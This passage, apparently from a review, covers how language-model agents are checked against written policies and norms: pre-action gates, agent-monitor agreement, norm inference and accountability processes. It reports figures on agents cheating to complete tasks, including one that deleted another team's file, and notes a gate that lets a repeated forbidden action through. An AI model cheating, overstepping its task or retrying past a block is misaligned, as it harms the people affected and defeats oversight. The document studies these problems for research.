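Kang and colleagues express this limit as a condition. Let D be the set of all situations in which an agent could depart from the procedure for the first time, and let C be the situations in which a check runs before the agent acts. Even a checker that never errs and can always block guarantees compliance only if

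C = D

By their count, 27 of the 50 telecom requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with 2 of the 43 airline requirements and 1 of the 28 retail requirements.

PolicyGuide turns the policy into a graph of steps in advance. Before the agent replies to each customer message, a second language model finds the first step the agent has not completed and tells the agent to do it. Software stores the position in the graph, so the model does not have to work it out each time. If the agent attempts a change before reaching that step in the graph, the software intercepts the first attempt but lets an immediate repeat through, so PolicyGuide cannot guarantee compliance.

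The table gives the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 completed in all four runs.

| Domain | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The average across the three domains rose from 42% to 62%, but the retail difference was not significant. On a 40-task telecom subset, neither the graph nor the second model was enough alone. The result was 33% with the graph in the agent's own instructions, 35% when the second model had the original policy without the graph, and 68% with both the graph and the second model.

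Kang and colleagues also checked whether the agent had followed the telecom procedure, using rules that two of them wrote independently and then reconciled. With PolicyGuide, the share of runs that both succeeded and followed every required step rose from 17.5% to 56.2%. With PolicyGuard it was 13.1%, as one would expect from a check that runs only when the agent tries to change the database. GPT-4.1 simulated the customer, as it did in JevAct's main telecom results, so these results could also depend on that choice. PolicyGuide cost 34 to 56 cents per task and made conversations take more than five times as long.

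### Newer models

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The most recent agent tested with a gate was Claude Opus 5.5, which *Think Before You Act* tested on telecom. Without a gate, it completed 99% of the tasks in at least one of three runs and 74.6% in all three. JevAct raised the share completed in all three to 82.5%. It sent back one draft in every ten runs, compared with 14 in every ten for GPT-4.1.

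Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives some idea of how current models behave without checks before execution. The company, which tests AI systems for safety, runs agents through 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat to complete an ordinary task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using.

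The tracker does not test gates, and cheating is different from breaking a company's written policy, which an agent can do through carelessness. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested open-weight agents on τ²-bench and found that they broke the policy when they had not checked it, and rarely after learning that an action was forbidden. gpt-oss broke the policy in 14% to 15% of conversations with or without a gate that checked the model's internal activity for signs of a knowing violation.

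An operator in an open system cannot choose which model a newcomer runs, so the range from 0.8% to 62.8% matters for gate design. Suppose a gate catches 90% of forbidden calls and wrongly refuses 2% of permitted ones. If 200 of every 1,000 calls are forbidden, the gate correctly refuses 180 calls and wrongly refuses 16. If a better agent makes 10 forbidden calls in 1,000, the same gate correctly refuses 9 and wrongly refuses about 20.

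## Can the same norms serve both the monitor and the planning agent?

One set of norms can serve both the monitor and the planning agent only if both checks give the same result for the same behaviour. Otherwise, an agent can find that a plan complies with the norms, carry it out exactly as intended, and still be reported for a violation. In 2014, Panagiotidi found little formal work on norms that suited both institutional monitoring and individual agents' reasoning and kept the two aligned.

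The checks are certain to agree under five conditions. The agent and the monitor must use the same norm text, give its terms the same meaning, and go by the same clock. The agent must also have a correct model of its environment, and the monitor must observe everything that matters to the norms.

### Why the two checks agree

Let P be the history the agent predicts its plan will produce, R the history the plan actually produces, and O the monitor's record of R. Each history begins early enough to include the events that brought the current norms into force.

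1. If the agent's model is correct, P = R.
2. If the monitor observes everything, O = R.
3. Therefore P = O.
4. If both sides share the norm text, the meaning of its terms and the clock, they apply the same test v, which returns "violation" or "no violation" for any history.
5. Therefore v(P) = v(O).

If the histories match in the facts that the norms mention, a plan will pass the agent's check exactly when the monitor would find no violation in carrying it out. Other facts, such as the colour of the courier's van, need not match.

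### What happens when a condition fails

The table removes one condition at a time, using the marketplace's 24-hour delivery norm and a parcel accepted at 09:00 on Monday. The last example uses the limited traffic zone instead.

| Condition removed | Agent approves, monitor reports a violation | Agent rejects, monitor would report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Same norm text | The limit is now 12 hours, but the agent's copy says 24, and it delivers at hour 18 | The limit is now 48 hours, but the agent rejects a delivery at hour 30 |
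| Same meaning | The agent counts leaving the parcel with a neighbour as delivery, but the monitor doesn't | The agent thinks it must hand over the parcel in person, but the monitor accepts a locker |
| Same clock | The agent's clock is ten minutes slow, so an arrival planned for 08:55 happens at 09:05 | The agent's clock is ten minutes fast, so it rejects an arrival that would really be at 08:55 |
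| Correct model | The agent predicts a three-hour drive that takes five hours, and misses the deadline | The agent predicts a five-hour drive that would take three |
| Full observation | The parcel arrives on time, but the locker's scanner fails | The agent rejects a route through the closed zone, which has no cameras |

A disagreement between the monitor and the agent doesn't by itself show which is wrong. The monitor is right in both examples of a faulty model, and the agent is right in both examples of incomplete observation. Operators also learn about only half of these cases. A reported violation may prompt someone to investigate, but if an agent needlessly rejects a lawful plan, the monitor has nothing to record.

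An agent can protect itself from small errors by leaving a margin. If it plans to deliver by hour 22, a slow clock or an hour's delay won't make it miss the deadline, but the agent will also reject more lawful plans. A margin doesn't help if the agent and the monitor disagree about what counts as delivery.

The monitor and the agent can also reach different verdicts on the same norm text if their programs evaluate it differently, for example by testing a norm's condition and expiration in a different order. Copying the monitor's norm engine into the agent's simulator, as Hübner and colleagues did, removes such differences but can't correct a bad prediction or a broken scanner.

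Designers have taken full observation for granted more often than any other condition. All the earlier monitoring proposals that Criado and Such reviewed assumed it. When a monitor misses some actions, it can fill some of the gaps by reconstructing them. The check before an action can also lack facts, as when Im's gate received a shortened conversation that left out an order's status.

### How newcomers learn the norms

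A newcomer needs a copy of the monitor's norm text before it can use it. The simplest solution is for the operator to publish the norms in machine-readable form. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) found that Web standards offered little support for this. The Web of Things, a set of standards for connected devices, lets a device publish a machine-readable description of what it can do, but the standards left norms, policies and preferences mostly to guidelines for human developers.

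Kampik and colleagues propose governing agents on the Web in three layers. Policies determine who may use a device or service, preferences guide each agent's own choices, and norms govern the organisations that agents join. In their example of a vaccination programme, a man who cares for a vulnerable relative asks for an early appointment based on his own reading of the eligibility policy, and the vaccination centre then checks whether he qualifies.

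That policy may change at short notice, for instance when a new variant of the virus appears, so a plan that complies when an agent adopts it may stop complying before the agent has finished. When the operator publishes a new version, it also has to publish the date it takes effect and a rule for plans already under way. Otherwise, the agent and the centre may apply different versions.

If nobody has published the norms, a newcomer can try to infer them. Some methods watch for sanctions and work out what the punished agent did wrong, but they learn little where almost everyone complies. Oren and Meneguzzi's method, in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, learns from compliant behaviour instead:

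1. The newcomer watches an agent and uses plan-recognition software to work out its goal and its plan.
2. It generates the other plans that could have reached the same goal.
3. It starts with a list of everything that could be obligatory in that kind of task, and deletes whatever the agent didn't do.
4. It lists as possibly prohibited whatever appears only in the alternative plans, and deletes anything it has seen an agent do in that kind of task.

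Suppose travellers from Aberdeen to Paris can change planes in London, Amsterdam or Dublin, and a norm forbids London. After two trips, the newcomer's lists of stopovers look like this:

| Trip observed | Possibly obligatory | Possibly prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Through Amsterdam | Amsterdam | London, Dublin |
| Through Dublin | None | London |

The method has found the prohibition. But it would also keep "be in Paris" as a possible obligation, however many trips it processed, because every successful trip ends in Paris whether or not there is an obligation to be there.

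In the basic version, a single traveller who broke the rule would remove London from the list for good. An extended version counts the evidence for and against each possible norm and keeps the norm if the ratio is above a threshold. If London appears in one alternative plan per trip, and 95 travellers avoid it while 5 don't, the ratio is 95/5 = 19, so a threshold of 10 would preserve the prohibition. However, travellers could avoid London just as often if it were lawful but expensive, and Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost can produce false norms.

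Oren and Meneguzzi describe one unpublished test, in which a newcomer watched drivers on a simulated road network. The norms required drivers to enter or avoid certain places, or banned manoeuvres such as left turns. When every driver complied, the method identified the obligatory and prohibited places and actions, though after only a few journeys it also listed many false obligations. The test used a simpler version of the method, in which norms applied to whole journeys. Oren and Meneguzzi give no figures and leave a detailed evaluation of the full method to future work.

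The newcomer also needs the same plan library as the agents it watches, which is a strong assumption when different parties build the agents. Inferred norms are therefore safer for planning than for monitoring. If the newcomer wrongly concludes that Dublin is forbidden, it loses one route when planning, whereas a monitor with the same mistaken norm would accuse innocent travellers.

### Agents that reason about norms and enforce them

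Several designs try to support both uses. Criado Pacheco's doctoral thesis, *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, develops an agent that reasons about norms and a separate system that enforces them. The agent extends the BDI design with one component that acquires norms and another that works out which of them currently apply. It decides whether to comply by weighing its own interests, the rewards or sanctions it expects, and an emotional factor. The enforcement system, MaNEA, monitors agents from the platform they run on. Criado Pacheco implemented MaNEA and a prototype of the agent.

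One experiment tested the agent as a firefighter in a simulated burning building. An obligation required it to abandon the rescue when the risk became too high, and a permission let it continue if it was about to save someone. The table compares this agent with a firefighter that had no norms and one programmed to leave above a fixed level of risk.

| Firefighter | Victims saved, of those who could be | Firefighters who survived | Combined success |
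|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Fixed rule | 74% | 62% | 40% |
| Reasons about both norms | 65% | 93% | 60% |

The firefighter in the last row valued the victims' lives as highly as its own. It saved fewer victims than the others but was far more likely to survive, so it did best on the combined measure.

The size of its advantage depends on the settings, which varied randomly across the simulations. In the most cautious third of the range, the fixed rule did slightly better, with a combined success of 45% compared with 44%. In the least cautious third, the fixed rule achieved 23%, compared with 68%. The fixed rule also lacked the exception for saving someone, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of reasoning about norms from the benefit of that exception. Nobody sanctioned the firefighter for staying, so the results don't show whether MaNEA's verdicts would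 have matched its decisions.

Agents can instead enforce the norms themselves. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin et al., 2024) puts a norm engine inside each BDI agent and extends an existing norm language so that sanctions have their own rules. It builds on a process with five roles. A detector notices behaviour that the norms regulate, an evaluator judges it and chooses any sanction, and an executor applies the sanction. A controller checks whether sanctions are working, and a legislator revises the norms.

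In one example, an agent, Alice, has three seconds to complete a task. If Alice fails and isn't dealing with an emergency, a rule creates a fine. A second norm gives another agent, Bob, two seconds to apply the fine. If Bob doesn't, a further rule requires Bob's removal from the system. Yan and colleagues applied the design to a production automation system as a case study.

An agent with such an engine could use the same norms to judge its own plans and the behaviour of others. But each engine works from its own agent's beliefs. If Alice knows about an emergency and Bob doesn't, Alice's engine will predict no fine while Bob's will conclude that one is due, even though their norms are identical.

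Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose teams in which people work with many agents based on language models. Each agent would check its behaviour at three points:

- **Goals:** An agent rejects or revises a goal that involves storing users' input in breach of a privacy norm.
- **Plans:** An agent that has to build a login system discards a plan that would write secret access keys into the code.
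- **Actions:** An agent carries out a compliant plan to log system events, but a wrongly configured library also records users' IP addresses. The agent detects this and removes the addresses.

In the last case, the agent's prediction was wrong, and no check of the plan would have revealed the problem. An agent that also monitors its own actions can repair such a violation before anyone else reports it, if it can observe the result.

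People in these teams would make commitments in ordinary language, and an agent would translate them into formal ones. In one example, a team leader says, "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours" (a pull request is a proposed change to the code). In the formal version, once someone has submitted the change, the leader will review it within 24 hours. If the change had been submitted 20 hours before the leader spoke, a monitor that counted from the submission would allow only four more hours, while the leader would think there were still 24.

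Dam and colleagues had implemented the core of the individual agent. They still planned to add reasoning about norms across a team and commitments between people and agents, and to run studies with professional developers.

### Can the norms stay in ordinary language?

Norms left in ordinary language would not need to be translated into a formal one. People, agents and monitors could all read the same sentence, and a language model could apply it to a plan or to a report of what happened. But each reader may still understand the sentence differently. NOMOS, FORGE and PolicyGuard, for instance, each counted something different as a customer's confirmation.

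*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) measured how well five models that accept text and images could judge compliance with five everyday norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six stories, which varied in whether someone complied and how others reacted. Each story also appeared as a four-panel comic strip.

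The models answered eight questions about each story, or 240 in each format. The questions were about what the norm was, whether someone had complied with or violated it, and whether anyone had praised, advised or scolded that person. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers.

| Model | Correct from text | Correct from images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
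| LLaMa-4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five | 95.3% | 83.6% |

The hardest stories involved a metanorm, a norm about enforcing other norms. In these stories, someone punished bystanders for failing to punish a violation. Median accuracy was 75%, compared with 96% for ordinary violations and 91% for compliance. This is a concern for designs like Yan and colleagues', where Bob can be sanctioned for not applying a fine.

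GPT-4o wrote the stories and drew the comic strips, which might have favoured it, so the researchers had another model redraw the six littering stories. GPT-4o still did best. All five models date from before 2026, so newer ones may do better. But the norms were familiar and the stories short, while a monitor may have to apply an unfamiliar company policy to a long record.

The test covers only judgements about finished events. None of the models had to plan anything, so it doesn't show how often a planning agent and a monitor would agree. A rough calculation is possible for yes-or-no questions. Suppose an agent judges a written plan correctly 95% of the time, a monitor judges images of the result correctly 84% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

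0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16 ≈ 0.81

They would therefore disagree in about one case in five, even if the plan went exactly as predicted. Using the same model for both would probably reduce the disagreements, but partly because both would make the same mistakes.

An operator can keep the norms in ordinary language and add an agreed test for the terms most likely to cause disputes. The marketplace could define "delivered" as the locker having recorded the parcel's number. Couriers could still read the rule, and software on both sides could apply the same test.

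### When the two verdicts differ

Because a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, someone has to find out what happened. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) sets out a process for this, based on research into accountability in government, business and other fields. The agent first gives an account of what it did. The party entitled to ask for the account then questions the agent, which can defend its decision or point to circumstances outside its control. Finally, that party reaches a judgement and decides on any sanction or other remedy.

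To take part, the agent needs a log. Cranefield and Oren say it should record the relevant facts at each decision, the options the agent considered, its choice and reasons, and the results it observed. To trace a disagreement to one of the five conditions, the log would also have to include the version of the norms, the time on the agent's clock and the predicted outcome. Suppose a courier's log shows a delivery at hour 23 under the current norm, but the monitor has no scan of it. The norm's text, the courier's clock and its prediction are then unlikely causes of the disagreement, and the investigator can examine the locker.

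The courier could also have invented the entry, so the investigator needs other evidence, such as the locker's internal record. If the agent filed its plan and prediction with a trusted third party before acting, it at least could not change them later.

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with a fictional earthquake, in which a robot delivers supplies hours late after meeting an obstacle that wasn't on its map. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot explains that its norm allowed a request only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The robot had followed the norm, so the operator lowers the norm's limit to one hour. Later, a drone falls from the sky because its battery check ignored the cold. The drone probably came from a warm country, and its battery model was wrong for the new conditions. The operator sends every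 drone a corrected model.

A monitor that returned only "violation" or "no violation" would have missed both causes. The example comes from a research agenda, and Cranefield and Oren haven't built the whole process. They credit Baldoni and colleagues with a practical way for agents to give accounts, implemented in JaCaMo. However, that method assumes the agents are fairly similar and share a view of their task. In an open system, agents may also have to argue about whose norms or model were right.

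Investigations use resources, and logs may contain private information about an agent's other clients. If a taxi driver estimates a journey of 20 to 30 minutes and takes 31, an inquiry is probably worthwhile only if the delay did real harm, such as making the passenger miss an expensive flight. Remedies can also cause new problems. After the supply robot's delay, the operator postponed the mapping drones' maintenance so that they could fly more often. Several stopped working a few days later, and a second inquiry led to a norm that operators must consult a technician before reducing maintenance.
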